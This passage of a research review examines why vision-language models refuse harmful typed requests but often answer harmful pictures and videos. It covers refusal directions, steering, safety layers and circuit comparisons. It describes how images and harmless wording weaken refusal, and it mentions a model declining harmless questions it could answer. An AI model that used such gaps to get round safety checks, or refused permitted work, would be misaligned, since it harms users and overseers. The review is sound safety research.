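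The size of the effect depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases at the first step of the answer. When they had another language model judge the answers, it classed 81 to 95% of those to requests with pictures as refusals before any correction, and the average gain fell from 41 points to 8. The two methods agreed on only 43% of individual labels. There was still a gain in 14 of the 15 combinations, so it is more certain that there is a gain than how large it is.

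The audit also compared a refusal direction, found by contrasting refused and answered text prompts, with the shift caused by adding a harmless picture. Earlier work had treated the two separately. Their cosine similarity was positive in all 15 combinations, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65.

The gap between this 0.35 and Wang and colleagues' 0.94 doesn't show that the studies disagree, because they compared different things. Wang and colleagues compared two harmful-minus-harmless vectors, one from text and one from drawn text. Yin and colleagues compared a refusal vector with the effect of simply attaching a picture. In the constructed example, the same model gives a cosine of 1 for the first comparison and 0.51 for the second, which is between (4, 0) and (3, 5).

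The 0.35 is also weaker evidence than it appears from the researchers' statistics. They calculate a probability of about 1 in 33,000 that all 15 cosines would be positive by chance, but this treats the cosines as independent. They come from only five models, and layers of one model are closely related. Counting each model once gives 1 in 32. Comparison with random vectors is also a weak test, because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so two unrelated differences of averages will often overlap more than random vectors do.

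Steering with the text direction raised refusal by 17 points on average, compared with 22 for the picture shift and a fall of 1 for random vectors. The effect varied widely, from none at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B to a rise from 18.8% to 77.1% at layer 20 of Pixtral-12B. It is hard to judge how much this steering reduces general ability, because the reported accuracies for the text direction and the picture shift are identical to three decimal places in all 15 combinations, on two separate test sets. Two different directions would be unlikely to produce identical results, so an error in the code or the tables seems more likely.

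### Do pictures push towards refusal or away from it?

D'Incà and colleagues found that both safe and unsafe pictures push activations towards refusal. Yin and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, that attaching a picture moves the model towards answering. They don't state the sign of their text direction, but subtracting it raises refusal, and they explain the overlap by saying that both contrasts run from refusal to compliance.

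Both may be right about their own models. D'Incà and colleagues analysed the push in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, none of which Yin and colleagues tested. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that an uninformative picture sharply lowered refusal in Pixtral-12B, which Yin and colleagues tested, but raised it in Qwen3-VL-8B, which D'Incà and colleagues analysed. The choice of requests may also contribute. Yin and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused as text, so adding a picture could only lower the refusal rate or leave it unchanged. D'Incà and colleagues used a captioning task that few models refuse. An experimenter therefore has to measure the offset separately in each model, including its sign.

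### Drift at right angles to refusal

Guo and colleagues asked whether the part of the shift that has nothing to do with the refusal direction also matters. They took 472 harmful requests in several formats and averaged the difference between each multimodal version and its text version. Calling that average g₀ and the text refusal direction r, they removed the part along r:

g = g₀ − (⟨g₀, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r

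They call the remainder, g, drift. In the constructed example, g is (0, 5), the part that ShiftDC leaves unchanged. They grouped multimodal inputs by the amount of drift and measured, within each group, how well the scores along r separated the harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. In all three models, as drift increased, separation fell and the share of harmful requests answered rose. They call this safety geometry collapse.

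The correlation alone proves little. Each kind of input occupied its own range of drift, with images drifting furthest, so the high-drift inputs were mostly images. Anything else that makes models less likely to refuse images would produce the same pattern. The text direction may also be noisy. It is computed from 520 harmful requests, split into those refused and those answered. If the models refuse about 97% of them, as Wang and colleagues' models did, the average for answered requests is based on only about 16.

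The intervention is more persuasive. Subtracting a multiple of g from the activations at every layer made the models refuse more harmful multimodal inputs, even though g is orthogonal to r, so subtracting it can't directly raise the refusal score at that layer. Subtracting (0, 5) would change nothing in the constructed model, but in the real models the refusal score rose in the middle and late layers. The later layers must therefore compute the refusal score differently depending on how image-like the activation is, and they do it better when the activation is more like text.

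The final version of the method first makes a small correction, measures how much the refusal score rises, and applies a stronger correction where the rise is large. On harmful image inputs that the model had understood, it cut the share answered from 82.1% to 17.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 83.8% to 48.5% in Qwen3-Omni-30B, with almost no loss of general ability. Adding the refusal direction itself cut the share to 3.5% in the smaller model, but also reduced that model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 25.0% to 9.2%. The drift correction was much less effective in MiniCPM-o 4.5, which still answered 65.4% of the harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench, down from 69.8%.

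If Guo and colleagues are right, a picture can weaken refusal without acting on the refusal direction itself, by shifting the activation to where the layers that feed that direction work badly. But they estimated the drift only from harmful requests, so it may include a weakening of the model's harmfulness signal when a request moves from text to another format. Removing the part along r doesn't remove that loss, because r separates refused harmful requests from answered ones, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Subtracting the drift could then add a harmfulness signal that later layers turn into a refusal. Against this, the correction raised refusal scores only weakly on harmless inputs, though those inputs came from a different collection and differed in more than harm. A cleaner test would estimate the drift from harmless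 requests in the same formats. If the correction still restored refusal, the cause would be the picture's form, and if it didn't, the model would be failing to register the harm.

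## From harm in a picture to the decision to refuse

To refuse a request about a harmful photograph, a model has to pick out the relevant details, work out that answering would cause harm, and act on that conclusion. We can't tell from a low refusal rate which step failed, and each failure has a different implication for whether text and images share a safety mechanism.

### Three ways to fail

If a user uploads the lock-cutting photograph and asks for the steps, the model might miss the bolt cutters and explain how to lock up a bicycle. This failure wouldn't be evidence against a refusal mechanism shared by text and images, because such a mechanism can't respond to information that never reaches it.

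The model might instead describe the bolt cutters correctly but fail to connect them with theft. It may recognise harm in pictures using different parts from those it uses for typed requests, or it may use the same parts but trigger them too weakly. It may also be bad at this inference for any kind of input. Hu and colleagues' test with captions suggests that this last problem is common, since the models they tested missed most of the harm even when all of it was in words.

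Or the model might recognize the theft in the picture and list the steps anyway. If it refuses typed requests that it recognizes as equally harmful, it would have a shared representation of harm for text and pictures, but that representation would lead to refusal only for text.

### Recognition without refusal in text

Zhao and colleagues, who showed that text models can register harm and still comply, also measured how often this happens. They scored each request by

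belief = average over layers of [cos(h, μ(harmful)) − cos(h, μ(harmless))]

where h is the activation at the last token of the request, and each μ is the average activation at that token over harmful or harmless requests. A positive score means that the request looks more like the harmful ones. Among harmful requests that the models had answered, the score was positive for 93.9% in Llama 2, 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. By this measure, Llama 2 nearly always registered the harm in the requests it wrongly answered, while the other two models failed to register it in more than 40% of cases. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary cut-off, as the researchers acknowledge, because the two groups overlap.

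The harmfulness and refusal signals can also change independently. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but their belief scores for those requests barely changed. Adding vision to a language model could in principle also weaken the route to refusal while leaving recognition of harm intact. *HARC* (2026) also extracts separate harmfulness and refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All these models are text-only, so the results don't show whether a harmful picture raises the harmfulness signal.

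### Pictures at the layers where safety acts

An early explanation for why harmful pictures don't trigger refusal is that they reach the relevant layers in the wrong form. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, gore and pornography, and had a vision-language model caption each one. They then asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or its caption, and counted how often the models avoided a toxic response.

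LLaVA-1.6 avoided one for 51.9% of the gun captions and 2.0% of the gun pictures. Qwen-VL-Chat's rates for knives were 88.7% and 5.4%. The language models inside these systems did about as well on the captions, so adding vision did not damage the safety mechanism for text. A description of a cigarette is hardly dangerous, so the gap between text and pictures is more informative than either rate.

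To find where the mechanism acts, they applied the logit lens at the last position and measured how each word's probability changed from one layer to the next:

D(word) = log [P(word at this layer) / P(word at the previous layer)]

They took the first layer at which an apology word such as "sorry" had the largest increase. Their prompt told the model to apologise if the input was toxic, so the increase in some of these layers may only reflect that instruction. But attention from the last position to the toxic words also peaked in these layers, and blocking it there lowered the defence rate more than blocking it in other layers.

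In the same layers, a picture's average activation was much less similar to its caption's than CLIP's vectors for the pair were to each other. Xu and colleagues conclude that the safety layers can't interpret the picture as they would the caption. Low similarity alone is weak evidence for this, because the modality gap can make activations dissimilar even when their content matches. So they also added the caption's average activation to every visual token. This raised the defence rate on harmful pictures, most when they did it in the safety layers.

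This intervention adds the harm in text form, through the caption's activation, so the model might be responding to the caption and still ignoring the picture. But the result does show that the refusal mechanism can use evidence of harm at the image positions, which rules out the explanation that it never reads from them.

Their second test is better because the model gets no caption of the picture when it is tested. In text-guided alignment, ordinary vision training includes an extra penalty that pulls each picture's activations towards those of its caption. For each layer, the penalty is

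−cos(I, C) + log[1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C))]

where I, C and R are the average activations for the picture, its caption and a related text retrieved from a database. The first term falls as the picture's activation approaches the caption's. The second is large if the retrieved text resembles the caption more than the picture does.

The training included no examples of refusing harmful pictures, but the model avoided toxic responses to 30.8% of gun pictures and 29.4% of knife pictures. Across the seven categories, it defended against pictures 53 to 77% as often as the underlying language model defended against the captions. The retrieved text might account for some of this, since the model also receives it during testing and the database includes 5,000 toxic texts. However, without retrieved text, the trained model still beat LLaVA-1.5, and giving LLaVA-1.5 the retrieved text barely helped.

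This is good evidence that these models had one safety mechanism for both text and images, and that pictures triggered it weakly because of the form of the activations they produced. The models were late-fusion systems with little safety training on images, so newer models may not have the same problem.

### A late signal

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the timing of the refusal signal matters as well as its strength. They collected words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and measured at each layer how closely the word scores at the last position matched this set.

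The signal was strong throughout the model for directly worded harmful requests, with or without a matching generated picture. For requests that disguised their purpose, it was weaker and peaked in later layers, and later still when the requests came with generated pictures. The later the peak, the more often the model gave a harmful answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model first has to combine the picture and text into something like a direct request, which leaves fewer layers in which to refuse it.

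Since a picture didn't delay the signal when the text was direct, much of the delay probably comes from inferring the harm rather than from processing an image. A text request that takes several steps to understand might cause a similar delay. The explanation therefore fits a single mechanism that starts late as well as it fits separate mechanisms.

The signal was still strong enough to help detect harmful prompts. A score that combined the most responsive layers separated harmful from harmless prompts on MM-SafetyBench with an AUROC of 0.997 in LLaVA and 0.910 in Qwen-VL. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Other differences between the two sets of prompts may have contributed to the separation, but the results suggest that models often have a refusal signal that is too weak, or appears too late, to change the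 answer.

### What the models miss

More recently, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) classified the failures by reading the answers in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They use "cross-modal safety drift" for cases where a picture makes a harmless-sounding question unsafe to answer. In their pilot test, the model responded safely, with a refusal or a warning, to 98.3% of requests when the hazard was in the words and to 53.3% when it was in the picture.

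The size of the gap depends on the test. On the HoliSafe benchmark, the researchers looked for refusal phrases, so a warning counted as a failure. By this measure, Qwen3-VL-8B failed to refuse 92.5% of harmless questions about harmful pictures. It also failed to refuse 27.1% of harmful questions about harmful pictures, so explicit harm in the text doesn't guarantee a refusal.

They then inspected 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers. Half came from VLSBench, where the picture is typically harmful, and half from SIUO, a benchmark in which the text and picture are each harmless alone. Of the 200 answers, 37% ignored the risk in the picture. For example, a user asked how to communicate clearly in a high-pressure situation, with a picture of a woman pointing a gun at a man, and the model gave general advice on public speaking and clear instructions.

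In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky element but missed its implication for safety. Asked how to swap the parts of "this mechanical item", it correctly identified a pistol and gave advice anyway. It advised treating the gun as if it were loaded, so it had registered some danger. It may not have recognized that helping could be harmful, or it may have recognized this and still not refused. We can't tell which from the answers alone. Relying on them also probably overestimates how often the model misses the risk altogether, because a model can register a gun without mentioning it.

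Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention at the layers most involved in refusal (layers 19 to 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B). In harmful typed requests that the models refused, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention. In requests with pictures that the models wrongly answered, visual tokens with a harmful meaning received 2.98%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the attention on text tokens and the second is a share of the attention on image tokens.

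If the last position gave 70% of its attention to text tokens and 10% to image tokens, the harmful words would get 11.4% of all attention and the harmful visual tokens 0.3%. If it gave 10% to text and 70% to the image, they would get 1.6% and 2.1%. These shares also depend on the number of tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly within the text and within the image, two harmful words out of 20 would get 10% of the attention on text, and eight harmful visual tokens out of 256 would get about 3% of the attention on the image. The comparison is also between successful refusals and failures, and it would be more informative to compare harmful pictures that a model refused with ones that it answered.

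*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that models recognize the objects in a picture but miss the danger. Its benchmark consists of pictures with a phrase printed on them, where any harm comes from the combination of picture and phrase. In one example, the phrase "look like a million bucks" appears over a device with banknotes coming out of it. A model described both parts correctly but missed the reference to counterfeiting.

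Six open models explained 96 examples, and another model graded the explanations. The six models described the pictures and the words adequately at least 87.5% of the time, but they explained why the combination was harmful only 52.1 to 76.0% of the time. When Saha and colleagues changed only the phrase, so that a harmful example became harmless, the models judged both versions correctly in at most 35% of pairs.

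This test measured judgement rather than refusal, and the open models surprisingly often made the opposite error, labelling harmless combinations as harmful. GPT-5.5 was the only model that reliably recognised the harmless ones. It scored 81.1 on a measure that weights both classes equally, compared with 67.3 for the best open model. So these open models readily call a picture harmful when asked to judge it, but similar models often answer harmless-sounding questions about harmful pictures.

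### Harm that a model can name but does not refuse

The difference between recognising harm on request and recognising it unprompted also matters for video. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 5,020 harmful videos, giving each model eight frames per video. When the accompanying question was explicitly harmful, the models on average refused 53.05% of the time and gave harmful answers 35.84% of the time. When the question was harmlessly worded but matched the video's topic, they refused only 14.22% of the time and gave harmful answers 48.33%.

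On a subset of 300 videos, the researchers separately checked whether each model could state the harmful intent that the video conveyed:

| Model | Stated the harmful intent | Refused with harmless question | Harmful answer to harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82.3% | 13.8% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.0% | 19.8% | 42.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.3% | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 92.7% | 19.4% | 36.1% |
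| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 93.7% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 95.7% | 19.3% | 47.8% |

Overall, the models stated the intent in 89.94% of checks. Even if the models had answered harmfully on every video whose intent they missed, those videos would account for only about a fifth of the harmful answers. This estimate is rough because the check covered only one of the three benchmarks and counted partial matches. The check also shows only that the models could recognise the intent when asked about it, not that they did so while answering a different question.

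Zhang and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from text and still-image data and scored the activations along it. In all six models, harmful videos with harmless questions scored lower than harmful text questions. In four of them, the videos with harmless questions scored higher than the harmless questions alone, which the researchers take as a sign that the harm in the video has some effect.

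This baseline has two problems. The experiment has no harmless videos, so the higher score could come from adding any video, much as blank pictures changed refusal rates in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. The harmless questions may also make little sense without the video they refer to. Qwen2-VL-7B declined 91.3% of them, which may explain why it was one of the two models whose score fell when the video was added.

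Finally, the researchers added a prompt that told the models to summarise the visual evidence and consider it when deciding whether to answer. Harmful answers fell from 48.33% to 0.80%. This suggests that the models can detect harm in a video and refuse once they have put it into words, perhaps using their text mechanism. But all the test videos were harmful, and InternVideo2.5-8B refused 99.1% of them, so the prompt might also have made the models refuse harmless videos.

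Models don't always extract the hazard from an image easily. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) tests whether models that plan household tasks deal with hazards along the way. The best models reached about 29% accuracy on fire hazards from images alone, and nearly 100% with text data about the scene. In a cluttered room, the main problem may be finding the hazard. For other hazards, the models mostly put finishing the task first, even when they knew enough to recognise the danger.

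A model can also fail to act on what it sees when no harm is involved. *When Safety Overrides Vision* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question in a sample of ordinary questions about pictures, but declined 32% of them when told to abstain if unsure. The researchers subtracted the direction that separates declined from answered questions, which worked best in late layers. The share declined fell to 9%, correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. The model therefore had the information to answer many of the questions it had declined.

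A model that detects harm and answers anyway would show the reverse pattern, with late layers favouring an answer despite evidence for refusing. This experiment suggests that could happen in principle, but it tested abstention on harmless questions, so it doesn't show that the pattern occurs with harmful pictures.

### Moving the signal from text to pictures

If the late layers refuse pictures as they refuse text, giving them the signal that a harmful sentence normally produces should be enough to cause a refusal. Xiao and colleagues tested this with the direction

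v = μ(harmful text that the model refused) − μ(risky picture requests that it answered)

Adding v at full strength moves the average failed picture request exactly onto the average refused text request at that layer. This raised the refusal score on the failed cases in both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Because one average comes from picture requests and the other from text requests, v may include the difference between pictures and text as well as the difference in refusal.

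Adding v generally raised the refusal score for harmless visual questions too. But the rise was much larger for risky requests at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma 3, just before the layers where refusal develops. Since every input gets the same vector, the extra rise must come from a difference already present in the activations for risky requests. That difference could be a faint signal of harm, but it could also be the topic, because the harmless questions were ordinary ones and not, for example, questions about guns in a museum.

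The researchers next trained the vector to disturb harmless inputs less, using VLSBench for the risky examples and leaving the model's weights unchanged. On SIUO, which they had not used in training, unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The untrained vector had already lowered the rate to 25.1%, so most of the reduction came from the original signal. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't just refusing everything. The vector also increased attention to visual tokens with a harmful meaning.

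In Gemma 3, the untrained vector reduced unsafe responses on SIUO from 68.9% to 11.4%, but it also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 62.8 to 56.0. Training the vector restored the score to 62.3. The harmless training examples came from MM-Vet, so this score isn't an independent check, but the model also recovered most of its loss on a different general test.

These results suggest that text and pictures share a late stage of processing. Adding v before the refusal layers was enough to make them respond to risky pictures, so those layers can turn a signal of harm into refusal for either kind of input. The results are less informative about the earlier layers, because v could be strengthening a weak signal of harm or supplying one that was missing.

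### Which failure is most common

In current open models, at least with clear pictures, most failures probably happen after the model has recognized the object. It identifies a gun or a device full of banknotes, then gives an answer that ignores what the object implies. Failure to recognize the object accounts for at most about 37% of the answers that Xiao and colleagues inspected, and the models in the other studies mostly described what the pictures showed.

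It is harder to say whether those models fail to detect the harm or detect it but fail to refuse. Xu, Jiang, Xiao and Zhang and their colleagues all measured signals of refusal, either apology words or directions that separate refused requests from answered ones. We would expect either failure to produce a weak refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score could distinguish the two failures if someone measured it on harmful pictures that a model answers. A high score would mean that the model had detected the harm but the link to refusal had failed, while a low score would mean that it hadn't detected the harm.

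Until then, the best guess is that the models can usually work out the danger but often don't when the question gives them no reason to. This would explain why they name the harmful intent of a video when asked but otherwise help with it, and why prompts that make a model describe the evidence have such large effects. If so, getting models to apply the recognition they already have matters more than giving them a new way to recognise harm in pictures.

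Making the models bigger doesn't seem to solve the problem. On SIUO, Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe responses 54.5% of the time, more than the 8B version, and Gemma 3 27B did so 59.9% of the time, somewhat less than the 12B version. GPT-5.5 judged harmful combinations much better, which suggests that the strongest closed models miss the danger less often. This doesn't show that they also refuse more reliably, and researchers can't examine their activations to find out which failures remain.

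## Circuits for the same task in text and in images

Xiao and colleagues' steering results suggest that the same late layers turn a signal of harm into refusal for both text and images. But each layer contains dozens of attention heads and thousands of neurons, and the model could use different ones for text and images. Researchers can check this by looking for the circuit that handles each kind of input and comparing the two. A circuit is a small set of components that can reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task. Nikankin and colleagues have the clearest method for comparing two circuits, though none of their tasks involves safety.

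### Five tasks in two forms

Each prompt has three parts: the data, which is either an image or a short text; a question about the data; and the last position, where the model begins its answer. The question is worded almost identically in both versions, so differences between the circuits should come mainly from the form of the data.

| Task | Text version | Image version | Gemma 3 12B accuracy: text / image |
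|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of seven objects | Generated picture of the objects | 89.3% / 73.4% |
| Arithmetic | Typed calculation | The same calculation drawn in black on white | 99.0% / 87.5% |
| Ordering | Description of four coloured objects in a row | Picture of the scene | 76.1% / 46.0% |
| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph of that person or landmark | 80.7% / 66.5% |
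| Sentiment | Description of a scene | Generated picture of the scene | 98.7% / 92.6% |

The researchers checked the pictures by hand. For factual recall questions, such as which sport an athlete plays, they removed photographs that gave away the answer, like one of a basketball player holding a ball. They also fitted every prompt to a template so that a given position always held the same type of token, and they used only questions with one-word answers.

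The models studied were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy was higher on the text version than on the image version in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Pixtral on counting and ordering.

### Finding a circuit

A component here is one attention head or one neuron at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts as two components. To score a component, the researchers pair each prompt with another that has a different answer, such as a list with two trees and a list with three. They measure the model's preference for the right answer with the logit difference, which is the decoder's score for the right answer minus its score for the other prompt's answer.

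Ideally, they would patch each component's activation from the second prompt into the first and record the change in the logit difference. A model has far too many components for this, so they use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

effect ≈ |(a′ − a) × slope|

Here a is the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ is its activation on the second, and the slope is the change in the logit difference per unit of activation. If an activation rises from 1 to 3 and the slope is −0.4, the estimated effect is 0.8. Because the slope varies, the method averages it over five points between the two prompts' input vectors. The result is still an approximation and can be wrong for a component whose influence changes abruptly.

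They then keep the highest-scoring components and set all the others to their activations on the second prompt. The faithfulness of the circuit is

F = (LD(circuit) − LD(none)) / (LD(full model) − LD(none))

where LD is the logit difference and "none" means that no component keeps its own activation. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5, the model with every component replaced has −3, and the model with only the circuit intact has 3.4. The faithfulness is 6.4 / 8, or 80%. They took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%, using three-quarters of the prompts to find the circuits and the rest to test them.

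The circuits contained 1 to 20% of the model's components for text and 3 to 20% for images. The image circuit was larger in every combination except one, where they were the same size. This is partly because an image has many more positions than a short text. Some circuits were probably larger than necessary. For example, Pixtral's image circuit for factual recall contained 20% of the components and had a faithfulness of 94.6%, so a smaller one might well have passed the threshold.

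### Measuring overlap

Nikankin and colleagues measured overlap by intersection over union, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one:

IoU = |T ∩ V| / |T ∪ V|

T is the text circuit and V is the image circuit. Comparing them requires matching positions across the two prompts, because each component includes its position. The question and the last position are easy to match because their tokens are the same in both prompts. Formatting markers make the match slightly uneven, so the score is the average of two comparisons, one with the text circuit mapped onto the image prompt and one with the image circuit mapped onto the text prompt. No single image patch corresponds to a word, so at the data positions the comparison ignores position and considers only which heads and neurons appear. Heads and neurons are scored separately and the results averaged,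 because neurons are so numerous that they would otherwise determine the score.

Large circuits overlap more by chance than small ones. To correct for this, they draw random circuits of the same sizes and compute

normalised IoU = (IoU − IoU(random)) / (1 − IoU(random))

A score of 0 means the circuits overlap no more than random ones, and a score of 1 means they are identical. The average score was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the question positions and 38% at the last position. The overall score of 18% is close to the plain average of these three.

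Near-zero overlap at the data positions isn't surprising, since words and image patches need different processing. The 12% overlap at the question positions is more informative, because the words there are the same in both versions. Some overlap at the last position is almost inevitable, because the model is choosing between the same answers.

The share of one circuit that also appears in the other can be much higher than these percentages. For two circuits of equal size, an IoU of 12% means that about 21% of each circuit is in the other, and an IoU of 38% means about 55%. Unequal sizes lower the score further. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL, the text circuit has 2% of the components and the image circuit has 8%. In a model with 1,000 components, the circuits would have 20 and 80. Even if the image circuit included all 20 text components, the IoU would be only 20 / 80, or 25%, and the normalised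 score about 24%. A low score can therefore mean that the image circuit contains the whole text circuit and many other components. The size difference probably matters less at the question and last positions, where both versions have the same number of tokens.

The random baseline shows how much overlap to expect by chance, but not how much to expect if one mechanism handled both inputs. The researchers don't report how much two circuits found separately from text alone overlap.

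### Swapping parts between circuits

A list of components doesn't show what the components do, so the researchers also tested whether parts of the two circuits were interchangeable. For the question positions, they measured

½ [F(T data + V question + T answer, on text) + F(V data + T question + V answer, on images)]

In the first term, the model runs on an ordinary text prompt. The components found with text stay active at the data and last positions, while the components found with images stay active at the question positions. The second term does the reverse for an image prompt. The swap only changes which components process the prompt normally and which get their activations from the second prompt.

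The faithfulness after each swap was rescaled so that 0 is the value for random components and 1 is the value for the original circuit. Swapping the components at the question positions or the last position made little difference. In every task, swapping the components at the data positions was no better than using random ones.

Two circuits can have low overlap and still be swapped successfully because a model can have several components that do the same job. For example, six attention heads might each be able to copy the name of an object from the question to the last position, with any three being enough. If heads 1 to 3 have the largest effects on text prompts and heads 4 to 6 on image prompts, the two circuits share no heads. But the model can still answer a text prompt with only heads 4 to 6 active, because they copy the same name when given the same words. The heads might rank differently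 just because earlier layers pass on slightly different activations for text and images.

Low overlap shows only that other components mattered more for text. The components for images may still be able to handle text, so the low overlap does not contradict the swap result. The swap does need the right kind of component, because random ones did worse.

The swap shows only that the image components can handle the text task when the experimenter disables the usual ones, not that they normally do. Salazar and colleagues had the same problem when blocking attention made models switch to a backup route.

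The type of picture may also affect which circuit a model uses. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Salazar and colleagues found that the route for locating an object depended on whether the picture was synthetic or natural. When they patched the question's tokens at every layer, the answer followed the patch 89.9% of the time for natural images but never for synthetic shapes. Three of Nikankin and colleagues' five tasks (counting, sentiment and arithmetic) use generated or simply drawn pictures, and a fourth uses simple rendered scenes, so their circuits might look different with photographs.

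If refusal worked like these tasks, a model would use different components to detect harm in text and in images, then use interchangeable components to process the question and begin the refusal. But refusal may work differently, because a question such as "How many trees are there?" specifies what to look for, whereas a user who asks for the steps in a photograph doesn't ask whether they are harmful.

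### How overlap depends on the unit

Other studies report different amounts of overlap, largely because they count different things. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, looked for attention heads that find relevant evidence in a long mixture of text and images. They scored each head by how much attention it paid from the question to the evidence, minus its score when the question was replaced with "N/A", and kept the top 5%.

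Across six models, an average of 51% of the top heads for finding text were also top heads for finding images. The overlap was 79% between text and text drawn as an image, so the models find drawn text mostly with the heads they use for text, as in Huangfu and colleagues' study of transcription. The 51% overlap is equivalent to an IoU of about 34% before any correction for chance, well above the 12% that Nikankin and colleagues found at the question positions. But the six-model study counted only heads, ignored token positions, and selected heads by their attention instead of their effect on the answer.

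It also shows partial overlap within one kind of input. As the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, only 60% of the top heads for finding images and 71% of those for finding text stayed the same. Yet the heads selected at one length remained essential at the other. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the heads selected at 8,000 tokens cut accuracy on the longest contexts to 0% for images and 9.1% for text. So a 51% overlap between text and images isn't much lower than the overlap within one kind of input at two context lengths.

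In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two visual tasks, drawing a box around an object and saying where it lies relative to another object. Patching showed that the two tasks depended on heads in much the same range of layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B. But in each of the three models tested, the tasks shared only two or three of their ten most important heads. Even so, removing the heads important for drawing boxes also badly damaged judgement of spatial relations.

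Both of these tasks use pictures, so the low overlap can't come from a difference between text and images and must come from the difference between the tasks, noise in the rankings, or both. Nikankin and colleagues kept the task constant, which rules out task differences but not noise. The result also shows that two tasks can use the same layers without sharing many heads, and that heads outside a task's top ten can still matter to it.

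In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) applied attribution patching to even coarser units, whole attention and MLP layers, while models answered factual questions about an entity either named in text or shown in an image. When the entity was named, every language model they tested relied on early layers at the entity's tokens and on middle to late layers at the last position. When it was shown in an image, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on the same two groups of layers, while three LLaVA models relied only on the later group.

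Both this study and Nikankin and colleagues' include Gemma 3 12B and a factual recall task. This study found that the model used the same layers for text and images, while Nikankin and colleagues found little overlap between the individual components. Both results can be true because different heads and neurons within the same layer can process each kind of input. Whether text and images share a mechanism in Gemma therefore depends on whether we compare layers or components.

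### Moving image activations to earlier layers

Since the swaps failed only at the data positions, the researchers looked there for the cause of the accuracy gap between text and images. For each visual token, they found the most similar activation among the tokens of the matching text at the same layer. The similarity was high only after the later positions had already received much of the information they needed from the image.

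If the text-like activations arrive too late, moving them to earlier layers should help. Back-patching does this by running the model twice. The experimenter first saves the activations at the image positions in one or more later layers, then inserts them at the same positions in earlier layers during the second run, so the model has more layers left in which to use them.

Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral. Back-patching also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of answering questions about photographs. Repeating it several times lowered accuracy for almost every model and task.

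Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help by itself. To test this, the researchers back-patched the text prompts too and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, although extra computation may account for part of the improvement. They also tried many choices of layers and reported the best one for each model and task, so the average gain is probably somewhat too high.

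Factual recall is the main exception. In Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, the text control gained more than the images in over half of the settings. Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest why. In their tests, 11 of 14 vision-language models answered factual questions less accurately from a picture of an entity than their underlying language models did from its name. The tests counted only pictures that the model had identified correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19% from pictures, while its language model scored 30% from names.

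Their explanation is that the early MLP layers look up facts about an entity, but LLaVA doesn't identify the entity in a picture until later layers. Probes for the object's identity were inaccurate in LLaVA's early layers and accurate throughout Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They tested the explanation on questions that the LLaVA models had got wrong and the language models they were built on had got right. Copying the language model's early MLP outputs into LLaVA corrected an average of 35% of the answers, compared with 16% for copying the same outputs to random positions and 13% for back-patching.

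On this test, back-patching did no better than a random control. Almost any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones, so the 13% may not reflect any use of the later activations. The test covered only three older models and one task, so it doesn't refute the gains on counting and sentiment, but it suggests that text-like activations from later layers aren't enough when a task needs the particular computation that early layers perform on words.

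Recognising harm may sometimes be such a task. To refuse to explain an unfamiliar device, a model may have to identify it and then recall what people use it for. If the model identifies the device too late, it would fail to recall the use, just as LLaVA fails to recall which country a glacier is in. The mechanism that already works for text would then fail on images because of timing. This explanation also fits the effect of reasoning in words. When Venhoff and colleagues asked Pixtral-Large to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 56% to 71%, while that of its language model rose only from 68% to 72%. Once the model has written the entity's name, later steps can read it as ordinary text.

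### Tracing a safety judgement

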